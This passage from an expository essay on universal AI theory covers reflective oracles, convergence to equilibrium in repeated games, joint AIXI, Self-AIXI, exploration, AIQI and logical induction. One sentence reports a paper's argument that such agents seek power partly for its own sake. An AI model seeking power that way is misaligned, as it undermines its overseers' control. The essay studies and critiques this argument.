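John Nachbar's results of 1997 and 2005 seemed to show that the problem has no general solution. They cover games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others and a player does worse if the opponent knows his move in advance. As Wyeth and colleagues restate the theorem, no class of strategies for such a game can meet four conditions together:

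- **Learnability:** each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry:** the class also contains simple modifications of its strategies, such as a strategy with its actions swapped.
- **Purity:** for some fixed ε above zero, every randomizing strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the class, which only ever takes actions that the original takes with probability above ε.
- **Consistency:** each player has a strategy in the class that is close to a best response.

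Matching pennies shows why these conditions conflict. Suppose Matcher, the player who wins when the pennies match, uses a strategy that is close to a best response. By purity, the class contains a deterministic counterpart of that strategy. By symmetry, the class also contains an opponent who works out what the counterpart would do and chooses the other side of the penny. If Matcher learns to predict this opponent, as learnability requires, Matcher could win every round. But Matcher's actual strategy keeps losing with probability above ε in each round, so it isn't close to a best response.

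The class of strategies that machines with a reflective oracle can compute avoids the impossibility result because it violates purity, which requires every strategy in the class to have a deterministic counterpart there. Wyeth and colleagues prove this with a strategy that goes through a list of all machines. In round t, it asks the oracle whether machine t would output 1 with probability above 1/2 in the current situation, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If machine t is deterministic, the strategy is certain to differ from it in round t. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list, so none can be a counterpart of this one.

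In their 2001 theorem, Dean Foster and Peyton Young add a small random number, drawn from a continuous range, to each payoff. A rational player randomizes only if two actions have exactly the same expected value, which now has probability zero. In a game like matching pennies, the players therefore don't randomize. A player who could predict the other's definite choices would exploit them, so if both are rational, they must fail to predict each other.

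Wyeth and colleagues reply that their class contains only countably many machines, so the payoffs can't be arbitrary real numbers. The oracle can also adjust the players' beliefs until two actions have exactly equal value, because it determines how to complete the probabilities of machines that never halt. The reply is correct, but it shows how much the solution depends on exact ties. If payoffs varied continuously, almost all of them would be uncomputable. A real player, who calculates values to a few decimal places, couldn't tell an exact tie from a near one.

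### A class that contains its own best responses

To solve the grain of truth problem, Wyeth and colleagues have to find, in the class of oracle-computable strategies, both a strategy that can represent a player's uncertainty about all the other players and a best response to it.

To represent the uncertainty, they need a strategy that dominates every strategy in the class. "Dominates" has the same meaning here as in the first section, not the game-theoretic meaning of being best whatever the others do. The rejection method above works if a machine can compute the prior weights. But Solomonoff's weights are only lower semicomputable, and there may be no machine that can approach the forecasts of such a mixture from below.

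The solution is a machine that obtains its own text, by Kleene's theorem, and asks the oracle about itself. Let m(x) be the probability that the mixture gives to a sequence x of actions, and z(x) the probability that the completed machine gives to it. Leaving out the observations, the machine outputs the next action s with probability

m(xs)/z(x)

The oracle lets the machine calculate z(x) to any accuracy, so the machine can approximate m(xs)/z(x) from below, which is enough to produce actions with the right probabilities. The oracle then distributes any missing probability, which can only raise the probability of an action. The completed machine therefore gives the longer sequence xs a probability of at least z(x) times m(xs)/z(x), which is m(xs), so it dominates the whole mixture.

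To find the best response, a machine first estimates the value of each action by looking ahead, much as AIXI does. Rewards lie between 0 and 1 and later rewards count for less, so the machine can bound how much the rewards beyond its horizon add to that value. For example, if each step counts for 90% of the one before, all rewards from 44 steps ahead onwards carry less than 1% of the total weight. The machine can reduce the error by calculating more, but it can never establish that two actions have exactly the same value. It therefore leaves the final comparison to the oracle, like the agents in the previous section.

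A player who believes that the others' strategies come from this class therefore has a best response that is also in the class. This solves the problem for any computable game. The class also contains every computable strategy, including tit for tat and its alternating opponent.

### Players who know the game

With this class, Kalai and Lehrer's conditions hold. Wyeth and colleagues conclude that if all players in a computable repeated game start with the dominant strategy as their belief about the others, then for every ε above zero, with probability 1, they play almost as in an *ε-Nash equilibrium* from some time on. This is a set of strategies in which no player could gain more than ε by changing only their own. The players don't have to know each other's payoffs.

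In matching pennies, players who care almost only about the current round end up choosing heads about half the time. The randomness again comes from the oracle, although a Bayesian player always has a deterministic strategy that it expects to do just as well.

The theorem doesn't determine which equilibrium the players reach. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it is an equilibrium for both players to always defect, so agents can reach an equilibrium and still do badly forever.

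The 2016 paper had suggested that its class of environments satisfied Kalai and Lehrer's conditions. Wyeth and colleagues, who include two of its three authors, write that it did not prove this or explicitly construct the class of strategies that the proof requires. The 2016 paper also stated that the players must know that the others are Bayesian, a condition Wyeth and colleagues find unnecessary. It mainly concerned players who do not know what game they are in, and the later work includes its convergence theorem for them with a more complete proof.

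### Players who don't know the game

An agent that has to learn both the rules and how the other players behave can keep playing a poor strategy forever. Leike and colleagues show this with matching pennies. Matcher repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails forever, and the opponent always chooses heads, so Matcher wins two thirds of the rounds. Either player could win every round by responding to the other's pattern, but with certain priors neither ever tries.

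Such priors, which Leike and colleagues call *dogmatic*, give a high probability to the hypothesis that any departure from the habit leads to zero reward forever. Suppose the opponent, who wins a third of the rounds, gives this a probability of 0.9. Breaking the habit then has an expected value of at most 0.1 per round, less than the 1/3 from keeping it. As long as the opponent keeps the habit, the hypothesis predicts the same observations as the truth, so its probability stays at 0.9.

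This agent has a grain of truth, predicts its own rewards correctly, and is rational given its beliefs. It still fails to act well because it learns only about the consequences of the actions it takes.

*Thompson sampling* avoids this by making the agent act on hypotheses that it doesn't consider the most likely:

1. Draw one environment at random, with probability equal to its current weight.
2. Follow the best strategy for that environment until all later rewards together make up only a small fraction of the remaining total.
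3. Update the weights and return to step 1, reducing the fraction towards zero over time.

With the numbers above, the opponent would draw an environment without the disaster about once in ten attempts. It would then break its habit, find that no disaster followed, and drop the dogmatic hypothesis for good. In step 2 it has to follow a single plan for a long time because many plans yield their rewards only late.

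Thompson sampling is *asymptotically optimal* in any environment in the agent's class: on average, the gap between the agent's expected future reward and that of the best strategy shrinks to zero. Leike and colleagues use this to prove their main result, which Wyeth and colleagues extend. If every player uses Thompson sampling over the class of oracle-computable environments, then in any computable game the probability that a given player is within ε of a best response approaches 1. The players may start out unaware that other players exist. The prior weights must now sum to exactly one because the agent has to sample from them, and Wyeth and colleagues could not find a way to remove this restriction.

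This guarantee is weaker than it sounds because it only compares the agent with what any strategy could earn "from now on". If breaking the habit leads to zero reward forever, an agent that uses Thompson sampling will probably find out by doing it. No strategy can then earn anything, so the agent counts as optimal from that point on. The dogmatic agent would have avoided this trap, but it also keeps its habit when there is no trap, an error the Thompson sampler doesn't make. I don't see how an agent could avoid both errors without knowing something about the dangers in advance.

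The agents also learn only about situations they encounter. Leike and colleagues note that these agents will generally not respond well in parts of the game that never come up in play, whereas agents that know the game and each other's strategies can.

### How far the guarantees reach

None of the convergence theorems bounds how long convergence takes. In a known game, the loss bound limits how badly a player can mispredict over all time, but not when the mistakes occur. An opponent could cooperate for a trillion rounds and then switch to a complicated strategy, with no earlier sign of the switch.

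The model also places no limit on computation. Looking 44 steps ahead, with two possible actions and observations at each step, means considering about 3 × 10²⁶ possible futures, and the agent has to do this with a mixture over infinitely many machines. With a suitable oracle, the strategies are limit-computable, but this is little help to an agent that must act by a set time. Fallenstein and colleagues conclude that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict other predictors, since the real world contains no reflective oracles.

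The guarantees for several agents also assume that all of them consult the same oracle. In simple cases, this assumption matters less once the agents can learn. The two agents in the corridor collide if their oracles favour different sides, but an agent that has seen the other step right twenty times will expect it to do so again, because always stepping right is a computable pattern. In more complicated games, an agent's behaviour may depend on its oracle in ways that no machine with the other agent's oracle can reproduce. The other agent then gives the true environment zero weight, and neither convergence theorem applies.

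## What happens when an agent predicts its own actions?

AIXI and its reflective variant predict what would follow each action, but not which action they will take. Their hypotheses take actions as input and don't assign probabilities to them. The most direct way to include the agent in its own world-model is to use a single mixture to predict everything that happens, including the agent's actions.

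### One mixture for actions and percepts

In *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Wyeth and Hutter (2025) study an agent that predicts its own actions, which they call *joint AIXI*. Researchers had usually assumed that it would fail, but apparently no one had analysed it in detail. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, an earlier account of AIXI, lists "Actions as random variables" among its open topics and mentions one alternative to AIXI's mixture that still seemed possible.

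Let a₁ be the agent's first action and e₁ its first *percept*, which is the observation and reward that follow. Joint AIXI applies Solomonoff's mixture m to the whole sequence a₁e₁a₂e₂…, as if a single program printed all of it. After a history h and an action a, the probability of a percept e is

m(hae)/m(ha)

Joint AIXI then plans as AIXI does, and takes the action with the highest expected total reward.

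This last step puts the agent's actions outside its hypothesis class. Every hypothesis in the class is lower semicomputable, but the agent's choice depends on comparisons between forecasts that are harder to compute. The agent also always takes the best action instead of drawing one at random from m. Part of every history therefore comes from a process that the class doesn't describe, so the usual loss bound does not apply. Wyeth and Hutter found it hard to guarantee anything useful about the actions, so they consider the worst case, in which an adversary chooses them.

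### When an action is evidence

In joint AIXI, a hypothesis gains weight if it gave the agent's action a higher probability than the mixture did. The agent's beliefs about the world therefore depend on which action it is considering.

Suppose a robot can take the lift or the stairs, and gives equal weight to two hypotheses. In the first, its battery is sound, it takes the lift with probability 0.2, and its reward is 1 for the lift and 0.9 for the stairs. In the second, its battery is faulty, it takes the lift with probability 0.8, and its reward is 0.1 for the lift and 0 for the stairs. The lift is better by 0.1 under both hypotheses. AIXI leaves the weights at 1/2, values the lift at 0.55 and the stairs at 0.45, and takes the lift. For joint AIXI, taking the lift would raise the probability of a faulty battery to 0.8, so the lift is worth 0.28. Taking the stairs would lower it to 0.2, so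 the stairs are worth 0.72, and joint AIXI takes them.

AIXI follows *causal decision theory*, which judges an action by what it would bring about. Wyeth and Hutter describe joint AIXI as following *evidential decision theory*, which judges an action by how well things would probably turn out, given that the agent had taken it. The robot illustrates a standard objection to evidential decision theory, since taking the stairs does not repair a battery. The theory is more attractive when two identical programs choose in separate rooms, because each program's choice is excellent evidence of the other's.

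An action is evidence about the world only if the agent's beliefs link the two. Wyeth and Hutter show that if the prior treats the agent's behaviour and its environment as independent, the agent predicts percepts with a mixture equivalent to AIXI's, up to a constant factor. They also describe a hybrid, which turns each joint hypothesis into an environment and reweights it only by how well it predicts percepts. With this hybrid, the robot's weights would stay at 1/2, and it would take the lift. The hybrid mixture dominates both AIXI's mixture and joint AIXI's.

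### A world that copies the agent's action

The difference between the mixtures also affects what an agent can learn. Wyeth and Hutter show this with a simple environment in which the agent chooses 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. One program in AIXI's class describes this rule. By dominance, AIXI's mixture always gives the correct rewards a probability of at least that program's weight, even if an adversary chooses the actions.

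Joint AIXI has no such guarantee. For some sequence of actions, the probability it gives to the correct rewards goes to zero. This follows from the theorem on repeated bits mentioned in the previous section, in *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011). In the paper's test case, each even bit repeats the odd bit before it. If the odd bits are actions and the even bits are rewards, this is the copying world. The paper's question came from classification, where a predictor sees, for example, an image of a letter and has to name the letter. The names may follow a simple rule even if no program could generate the images.

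If Solomonoff's forecast for the correct even bit keeps falling to 0.9 or below on the sequence, each such forecast multiplies the probability of all the correct rewards so far by at most 0.9. After 100 such forecasts, that probability is below 0.00003.

The missing probability does not go to the wrong reward. It goes to programs that stop printing. To find histories where this happens, choose a number n and build a string like this:

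1. Start with the empty string.
2. Approximate m from below, more and more closely, until one of the two possible continuations turns out to have a probability above 2⁻ⁿ. Add the opposite bit to the string.
3. Repeat step 2 for as long as such a continuation turns up.

Each new bit excludes more than 2⁻ⁿ of the probability, so the string stops growing after fewer than 2ⁿ bits. At that point, neither continuation has a probability above 2⁻ⁿ. But a program needs only the number n to generate the string, so the string's own probability is at least about 1/n², up to a constant factor. For n = 20, the two continuations together receive less than a thousandth of the string's probability, again up to a constant. Almost all the rest belongs to programs that print the string and then output nothing more. Lattimore and colleagues join such strings for suitable values of n, then double every bit to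 fit the copying pattern.

The damage is limited because the probability of the correct bit always stays above some positive constant. An agent that only needed to know which reward was more likely could still get this right in the long run. But Joint AIXI uses the probabilities themselves, and its formula for expected reward counts the missing probability as zero reward. It could therefore undervalue an action because it assigns a high probability to nothing following it.

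Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, think the failure occurs for some universal mixtures but not for others.

### Rescaling the forecasts

Since the problem comes from programs that stop producing output, one remedy is to leave them out of each forecast. *Normalization* does this by dividing the probability of each possible next symbol by the sum of these probabilities. If the correct bit has probability 0.3 and the wrong bit has 0.001, normalization changes these to about 0.997 and 0.003.

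Lattimore and colleagues proved that the normalized mixture learns any computable rule for selected bits, regardless of how the other bits are generated. Wyeth and Hutter apply this result to agents. In every deterministic environment in AIXI's class, the probability that the normalized joint mixture assigns to the correct percept approaches 1, even if an adversary chooses the actions. The only condition is that the percepts never stop.

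The proof depends on the difference between a program that merely stops printing and one that announces that its output is complete. Because the rule is computable, a program can detect the first bit that breaks it. Any program that breaks the rule can therefore be converted into one that prints everything before its first wrong bit and then announces that it has finished. On any infinite sequence, the probability of printing exactly the bits so far and announcing the end becomes negligible compared with the probability of printing at least those bits. The predicted probability of a wrong next bit therefore goes to zero.

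Lattimore and colleagues knew the fact about infinite sequences only from an unpublished proof by other mathematicians. Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public version, but their own proof doesn't need it. They show that the sum of the squared forecast errors on the bits that the rule determines is bounded. The bound grows very quickly with the complexity of the rule. If the shortest program for a rule grows from 20 to 30 bits, the bound rises by a factor of more than a million, but by a factor of less than six for classification rules that run within a fixed time limit.

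If the errors are not squared, their sum can grow without bound, even when the correct label is always 0, if an adversary chooses the inputs. Over N steps, the total error can be at least on the order of log N/(log log N)². With base-2 logarithms and ignoring a constant factor, this is about 1.2 after a billion steps and about 10 after 2¹⁰²⁴ steps, so the problem is mainly of theoretical interest.

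Bauwens and Kuznetsov add that the total error stays bounded if the predictor takes the inputs as given and assigns probabilities only to the labels. The literature on AIXI uses the same kind of probability, with AIXI's actions taken as given. Predicting one's own actions therefore increases the error, at least when those actions follow no pattern that the mixture can learn.

The positive result covers only deterministic environments, so it doesn't apply to a slot machine that pays out at random 30% of the time. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that it extends to random environments, but the question is open.

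### Would joint AIXI ever choose the bad actions?

Unlike the adversary, which chooses actions that spoil the forecasts, joint AIXI chooses actions that it expects to bring reward. In the copying world, the best action is always 1. If joint AIXI settled on it, the history would be 1, 1, 1, 1 and so on, which Solomonoff's mixture learns even without normalization.

This doesn't prove that joint AIXI is safe from such sequences in every environment. No program can generate the bad sequences, but joint AIXI's actions need not be computable either, so the sequences' uncomputability is no reason to think that it avoids them. Wyeth and Hutter therefore don't know whether joint AIXI learns to behave well in reasonable environments. Their theorem shows that it lacks one of AIXI's guarantees, but doesn't show that it behaves badly.

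A reflective oracle removes the difficulty because it allows a machine in the agent's class to generate the agent's actions. Wyeth and Hutter see no reason to treat such an agent's actions as adversarial, and they consider reflective AIXI an excellent and perhaps underappreciated approach.

### An agent with a model of its own habits

Another kind of agent predicts its actions and percepts separately. Elliot Catt, Jordi Grau-Moya, Marcus Hutter and colleagues introduced this agent, *Self-AIXI*, in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023). It has one mixture over environments and another over *policies*, which are rules that give the probability of each next action after any history. It doesn't know which policy it follows, so it watches its own actions and updates the weights of the policies by Bayes' rule.

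For each available action, Self-AIXI calculates how much reward it would expect if it took that action now and then behaved as its policy mixture predicts. It takes the action with the highest expected reward. AIXI instead has to work out the best action for every situation that might arise later.

Wyeth and colleagues compare Self-AIXI with practical learning systems that search through many possible future actions and then train a model to imitate the result. Self-AIXI uses such a model without the search. They think human planning may be similar, since people make plans without knowing which strategy they will end up following. The design also resembles Daniel's suggestion in the forum discussion on self-models, where a second model predicted what the system would do after the action it was considering.

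A small game illustrates both the method and its weakness. In each round, the agent chooses A or B. A ends the round with a reward of 0.4. B leads to a second choice, between a reward of 1 and no reward. Once AIXI knows the rules, it values B at 1 and chooses it. Suppose Self-AIXI also knows the rules and cares only about the current round, but its policy mixture assigns probability 0.3 to taking the reward at the second choice. It values B at 0.3 and chooses A. If it reached the second choice, it would take the reward and learn something about itself. But it always chooses A, so it may never correct its mistake. The player with a dogmatic prior in the previous section was stuck for a similar reason, but Self-AIXI's mistake is about its own behaviour.

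Because the two mixtures are separate, Self-AIXI's actions are not evidence about its environment. As Meulemans and colleagues point out, it models itself, but not as part of the environment. Its actions are still evidence about what it will do later. Suppose it gives equal weight to a restrained policy, which takes each biscuit it is offered with probability 0.1, and a greedy one, which does so with probability 0.9. Taking one biscuit raises the weight of the greedy policy to 0.9 and the probability of taking a second from 0.5 to 0.82. The agent might refuse the first biscuit because taking it would be evidence that it will take the second.

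Wyeth and colleagues note that a formula in the 2023 paper omits this update. Taken literally, the formula would make Self-AIXI causal instead of evidential, which they think was probably unintended.

### Putting the agent's policy in its own class

Catt and his co-authors argued in a 2023 paper that Self-AIXI eventually performs as well as AIXI. Their argument assumes that the policy class contains Self-AIXI's own policy, since otherwise its predictions about itself may not become accurate. This is the grain of truth problem again, and they did not construct a class that solves it in that paper.

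Wyeth and colleagues solve this problem with the class from the previous section, the policies that machines with a reflective oracle can compute. Self-AIXI's policy is in this class for the same reason the best responses were. If the environments use the same oracle, the solution works for a mixture over every environment that a machine with the oracle can generate.

This repairs only one gap in the argument. The 2023 paper also assumes that the agent is "reasonable off-policy", which concerns situations that its own behaviour doesn't lead to. Wyeth and colleagues leave this condition aside. They call it technical and slightly unnatural, and note that no one has shown it holds for any combination of policies and environments. The game with A and B shows why a condition like this matters. If the agent's own policy has positive weight, the agent learns to predict that it will choose A, but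 it need not learn what it would do after B.

In *Universal AI maximizes Variational Empowerment*, Hayashi and Takahashi (2025) rely on the original claim that Self-AIXI converges to AIXI, which they treat as proven. They use it to argue that such agents seek power partly for its own sake, because they prefer situations in which their actions can lead to many different outcomes. If Self-AIXI does not converge to AIXI, this argument fails.

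### Learning about oneself by acting at random

In *A Model-Free Universal AI*, Kim and Lee (2026) call the assumptions in the 2023 proof unjustified and credit Wyeth with pointing this out. Their remedy is random exploration, in which the agent at each step takes the action it considers best with probability 1 − τ and otherwise picks an available action at random.

If τ is 0.1 in the game above, the agent chooses B in at least 5% of rounds. After choosing B, it takes the reward of 1 with probability 0.95, so it learns that B is worth about 0.95 and begins to prefer it. Because it still explores, it earns about 0.92 per round instead of 1. Kim and Lee's general result has the same limitation, since Self-AIXI with exploration eventually comes within some ε of the best possible expected reward, where ε depends on τ.

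Their proof has three steps:

1. The true environment and the agent's own policy both have positive weight, so the agent's predictions about what it will do and experience become accurate.
2. Exploration gives every sequence of actions some chance of occurring. A large error about any short departure from the agent's habits would therefore show up in its overall predictions. Once those are accurate enough, the agent also judges actions well during such departures.
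3. If changing a single action would gain little at any point along these departures, then a completely different plan would also gain little, because rewards beyond the end of the departures hardly count.

The second step can require extremely accurate predictions. Kim and Lee's main theorem, which uses the same argument for a related agent, gives explicit settings. If each step counts for 90% of the one before and ε is 0.1, the agent may explore on at most one step in a thousand, and the proof must cover departures of about 38 steps. With two actions, the probability of a particular departure can be as low as 0.0005³⁸, or about 10⁻¹²⁵. The proof guarantees nothing until the errors in the agent's predictions are smaller than that. An agent may well learn much faster, as in the game with A and B, but the theorem doesn't give a time by which it will have learned enough.

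Random exploration can also be dangerous. If one of its two actions would destroy it, an agent that explores on one step in a thousand will take that action by accident after about 2,000 steps on average. As with Thompson sampling, the agent still qualifies as optimal under the guarantee afterwards.

### Predicting rewards instead of actions

Kim and Lee mainly study an agent that has no model of its environment or its policy. This agent, *Universal AI with Q-Induction* (AIQI), directly predicts the total reward that will follow each action over a fixed number of steps. It learns to do this from its own history, where it can see how much reward followed an earlier action once those steps have passed. It usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward, but sometimes explores at random. Kim and Lee prove that it, too, eventually comes within ε of the best possible expected reward.

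AIQI can eventually act almost optimally without a model of itself, but its predictions still involve self-reference. The rewards that follow an action depend on what AIQI does next, so the correct prediction depends on its own policy, which in turn depends on its predictions. Its hypothesis class must therefore contain a correct account of how its own behaviour affects its rewards. Kim and Lee use a reflective oracle to meet this condition.

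AIQI also has trouble learning from another agent's experience. Suppose it studies records of the game from a player who reached the second choice many times but took the reward of 1 only 30% of the time. In these records, B brought an average reward of 0.3, so AIQI will initially choose A. AIXI can learn from the same records that it can take the reward of 1 itself, so it will choose B. Kim and Lee prove that in some environments AIQI fails this way no matter how long the records are, even though another agent could learn from them to act optimally.

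## What can an agent with limited computing time believe about itself?

The guarantees for the self-predicting agents in the last three sections depend on an oracle that no computer can run. A real agent has only its source code and limited computing time. The first section described a program that knows it will turn left at noon if the trillionth binary digit of √2 is 1, but hasn't computed the digit.

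In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) distinguish two reasons why an onlooker may not know what a computer will output. The onlooker may not know the input, perhaps because it depends on a coin toss that nobody has seen, in which case looking at the coin removes the uncertainty. Or the onlooker may know both the program and the input but not have had time to work out the result. This is logical uncertainty, which can be removed by thinking alone.

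As the first section explained, a Bayesian cannot have logical uncertainty. If the 87,653rd digit of π is a 7, for example, a perfect Bayesian must be as sure of this as it is that 1 + 1 = 2, because "1 + 1 = 2" implies every mathematical truth. The statistician I. J. Good pointed out this problem in 1950. Later proposals let an agent ignore an implication until it has found a proof, but they don't settle what the agent should believe before then.

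### Knowing one's own probabilities, but not exactly

Self-knowledge is difficult even without a time limit. In 1936 Alfred Tarski proved that a formal language rich enough for arithmetic cannot define truth for its own sentences. If it could, it would contain a *liar sentence*, which is true exactly when it is not true. In 2013 Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász replaced truth with probability. *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (MIRI, 2013) describes the result as a "loophole" in Tarski's theorem.

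Their agent is *coherent*. It gives every theorem probability 1 and every contradiction probability 0, and its other probabilities add up as they should. Write P(φ) for the probability it gives to a sentence φ. Its language also contains a symbol ℙ for its own probabilities, so it can have beliefs about them. The *reflection principle* requires, for every sentence φ and all fractions a and b:

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < ℙ(φ) < b") = 1

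For example, if the agent gives rain a probability of 0.7, it is certain that this probability lies between 0.69 and 0.71, and also between 0.6999 and 0.7001. It can be certain to within any positive margin of error, but the principle doesn't require it to be certain of the exact value.

This is enough to make a liar sentence harmless. Let G be the sentence "my probability for G is below 0.5".

- If P(G) were 0.3, the agent would be certain that its probability for G lies between 0.2 and 0.4. It would then be certain of G, so P(G) would be 1.
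- If P(G) were 0.7, the agent would be certain that its probability lies between 0.6 and 0.8. It would then be certain that G is false, so P(G) would be 0.
- If P(G) is 0.5, the agent is certain that its probability lies between 0.499 and 0.501, but not on which side of 0.5. There is no contradiction.

An agent that knew the exact value would be certain that G is false, and the paradox would return. The case of the contrary machine that consults a reflective oracle is similar. In both cases, a fixed-point theorem guarantees that a consistent assignment of probabilities exists.

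The proof of the principle doesn't provide a way to calculate the probabilities, and no program could calculate them, because a coherent agent has to be certain of every theorem. Such an agent therefore has no logical uncertainty, which is another defect.

The agent gives probability 0 to "my probability for G is below 0.5 by more than 1/10", and likewise for 1/100, 1/1,000 and every smaller margin. But it gives probability 0.5 to "my probability for G is below 0.5", which can be true only if one of those statements is true. It also cannot be certain that it knows its own probabilities to within every margin, because it would then be certain that its probability for G is exactly 0.5, and so that G is false. The agent therefore obeys the reflection principle in every single case without being sure that it always does.

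Catrin Campbell-Moore's *How to Express Self-Referential Probability* (2015) instead builds on Saul Kripke's theory of truth. It formulates introspection with a truth predicate, so that if it is *true* that the agent's probability for a sentence is at least some value, then the agent is certain that it is. In Kripke's theory, liar sentences are neither true nor false, so a principle of this form need not apply to them.

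### Beliefs as prices

Garrabrant and colleagues do not require an agent's beliefs to be coherent at any finite time, so that a program can compute them. They treat the beliefs as prices in a market. A share in a sentence is worth $1 if the sentence is true and nothing if false, so a price of 75 cents represents a probability of 0.75. The agent sets new prices every day and must buy and sell shares at those prices.

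The agent also has access to a *deductive process*, a program that slowly adds proven sentences to a list. On day n, the list might contain every theorem that can be proved in at most n characters from Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for whole numbers.

A *trader* is a program that tries to profit from the agent's mistakes. Its running time on day n can grow no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n³. Each day it chooses how many shares to buy or sell based on all prices so far, including that day's. Its orders must change continuously with the prices, so a tiny change in price can't turn a large purchase into a large sale. A trader doesn't need to interpret the sentences. For example, it could compare the price of each sentence with the price of its double negation, buy the cheaper one and sell the other.

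We calculate the value of a trader's shares and cash under each assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences that fits the list of proven sentences so far. A trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed limit but rise without bound. Suppose the agent prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof appears on day 10, the trader is never down more than $5, and it gains 50 cents a day after that day.

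A trader can make money even if none of its shares ever pays out. Suppose it buys ten shares of φ at 20 cents and ten shares of ψ at 30 cents, for $5 in total. Once the list includes "φ or ψ", these shares are worth at least $10 under every remaining assignment, even if neither φ nor ψ has a proof.

A *logical inductor* is a computable sequence of prices that no trader of this kind can exploit. The definition relaxes the requirement in a classic argument for probability theory. Frank Ramsey and Bruno de Finetti argued that a bookmaker can sell a *Dutch book*, a set of bets that is certain to lose money, to anyone whose beliefs are incoherent. A bookmaker who knows a logical fact that the agent doesn't can also do this, so only an agent that knows every logical fact is safe. Garrabrant and colleagues rule out only unlimited profits that an efficient program could make at bounded risk. *A Formal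 Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017) notes that the definition would also work with a different standard of efficiency.

### Finding prices that no trader can exploit

Garrabrant and colleagues prove that logical inductors exist by giving an algorithm for one. On day n, it does the following:

1. Take the first n traders from a list of all traders.
2. Run each trader with budgets of $1, $2, $3 and so on, scaling down any trade that could exceed the budget. Add up all the trades, giving trader number k with a budget of b dollars a weight of 2⁻ᵏ⁻ᵇ. The result is one combined trader.
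3. Search for prices at which the combined trader gains at most 2⁻ⁿ dollars from the day's trades, whichever sentences turn out to be true.

Step 3 looks circular because the prices depend on the trades and the trades depend on the prices. Suppose that at price p the combined trader orders

3·(0.5 − p) + (0.2 − p)

shares of some sentence, where a negative number means that it sells. Adjust the price by adding the number of shares ordered, but keep it between 0 and 1. At a price of 0.425 the orders cancel out, so the price stays where it is and the combined trader gains nothing. If the trader wanted to buy at every price below $1, the price would rise to $1, where buying cannot be profitable.

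With many sentences, the orders for one may depend on the prices of others. Because the orders vary continuously with the prices, Brouwer's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some set of prices still exists at which no price moves. The algorithm tries lists of fractions as prices until it finds a list close enough to such a set.

The combined trader can gain at most 1/2 + 1/4 + 1/8 + … dollars, or $1 over all time. If one of the traders exploited the market, the combined trader would receive a fixed fraction of its unlimited profits, while all the others together could lose at most $2. The combined trader's gains would then be unlimited, which contradicts the $1 limit. So no trader on the list exploits the market.

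The same calculation gives a limit on how much a particular trader can earn. If trader number 20 is never more than $1 down, it can make at most 3·2²¹ dollars (about $6.3 million) from day 20 on. If the trader makes 50 cents on each mispriced sentence, the agent could misprice more than twelve million sentences before the trader reaches that limit. A trader that reinvests its winnings could reach the limit after a few dozen successful bets, but it might have to wait a very long time for each bet to pay out.

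### A sentence about its own price

The sentence "my price today is below 50 cents" has a separate version for each day. It can refer to itself in much the same way that a program can obtain its own text. If the price is below 50 cents, the sentence is true and a share is worth $1. Otherwise, the share is worth nothing.

Suppose the price were 48 cents or less on infinitely many days. A trader could then buy a full share at 48 cents or below, a fraction of a share between 48 and 49 cents, and nothing at 49 cents or above. Every share it buys pays $1, because the price was below 50 cents when the trader bought it. If the trader never holds more than one share that the deductive process has yet to confirm, it never risks more than 49 cents, and its total profit grows without limit, by at least 51 cents per share. This would exploit the market, so the price can be that low on only finitely many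 days.

Similarly, a trader that sells at high prices ensures that the price is 52 cents or more on only finitely many days. The argument works for any range around 50 cents, however narrow, so the price tends to 0.5. If the sentence contained 0.8 instead of 0.5, the price would tend to 0.8.

The argument shows why traders' orders must be continuous. If a trader could buy at every price below 50 cents and sell at 50 cents or more, no price would balance its orders. A continuous trader has to change gradually from buying to selling, so at some price it does neither.

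A reflective oracle handles the corresponding machine by answering at random. Here, a program computes the price without any randomness, so the sentence is definitely true or definitely false, and anyone with enough time can find out which by calculating the price. The price is therefore off by about 50 cents every day, but the traders cannot tell in which direction. If they could predict that the price would be just below 50 cents, they would buy and push it up.

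### What a logical inductor learns about itself

The theorems on self-knowledge assume that the axioms behind the deductive process are consistent and strong enough to describe computations. They concern sequences with one sentence for each day, where a program can write down the nth sentence in time that grows no faster than a power of n. The program doesn't have to find out in that time whether the sentence is true.

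An agent of this kind can learn facts about a program's outputs long before it can compute them. Suppose a robot's steering program always outputs "left", "right" or "straight", but takes longer and longer to run for later inputs. Each day the inductor prices the sentence "on input n, the program outputs one of these three". The price tends to $1, even if there is no general proof and the deductive process takes years to confirm each case. Garrabrant and colleagues compare the inductor to the mathematician G. H. Hardy, who might come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproven claims after verifying enough earlier ones.

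The inductor can't learn such a definite rule if the direction depends on distant digits of √2. If half of the digits are 1, and no efficient method, even one that uses the market's prices, can pick out a subsequence with a different proportion, then the price of "the program will turn left" on day n tends to 0.5 as n grows. Once the deductive process works out a digit, the price of the sentence that depends on it moves towards 0 or 1.

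The inductor also learns its own current prices. Suppose it prices a new sentence φₙ every day, and consider the statement "today's price of φₙ is between 0.6 and 0.8". The *introspection* theorem uses a margin that shrinks to zero over time. The price of the statement tends to 1 on days when the price of φₙ is inside the range by more than the margin, and to 0 on days when it is outside by more than the margin. When the price of φₙ is within the margin of 0.6 or 0.8, the theorem guarantees nothing, which is why it is compatible with the result about "my price today is below 0.5". Like the reflection principle, the theorem provides self-knowledge only up to a small error, but a program can compute these beliefs. The guarantee is about the long run, so the inductor can still be wrong about a particular price on a particular day.

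Garrabrant and colleagues prove two further theorems about future beliefs. Let f(n) be a day later than day n that a program can calculate in time at most some power of f(n).

- Today's price of φₙ and the price that the inductor expects φₙ to have on day f(n) become equal in the long run. The inductor therefore doesn't go on thinking that a sentence is improbable while expecting to find it probable tomorrow.
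- If the inductor supposes that the price of φₙ on day f(n) will be above some value, such as 0.95, then under that supposition it gives φₙ a probability of at least about 0.95, even if today's price is much lower.

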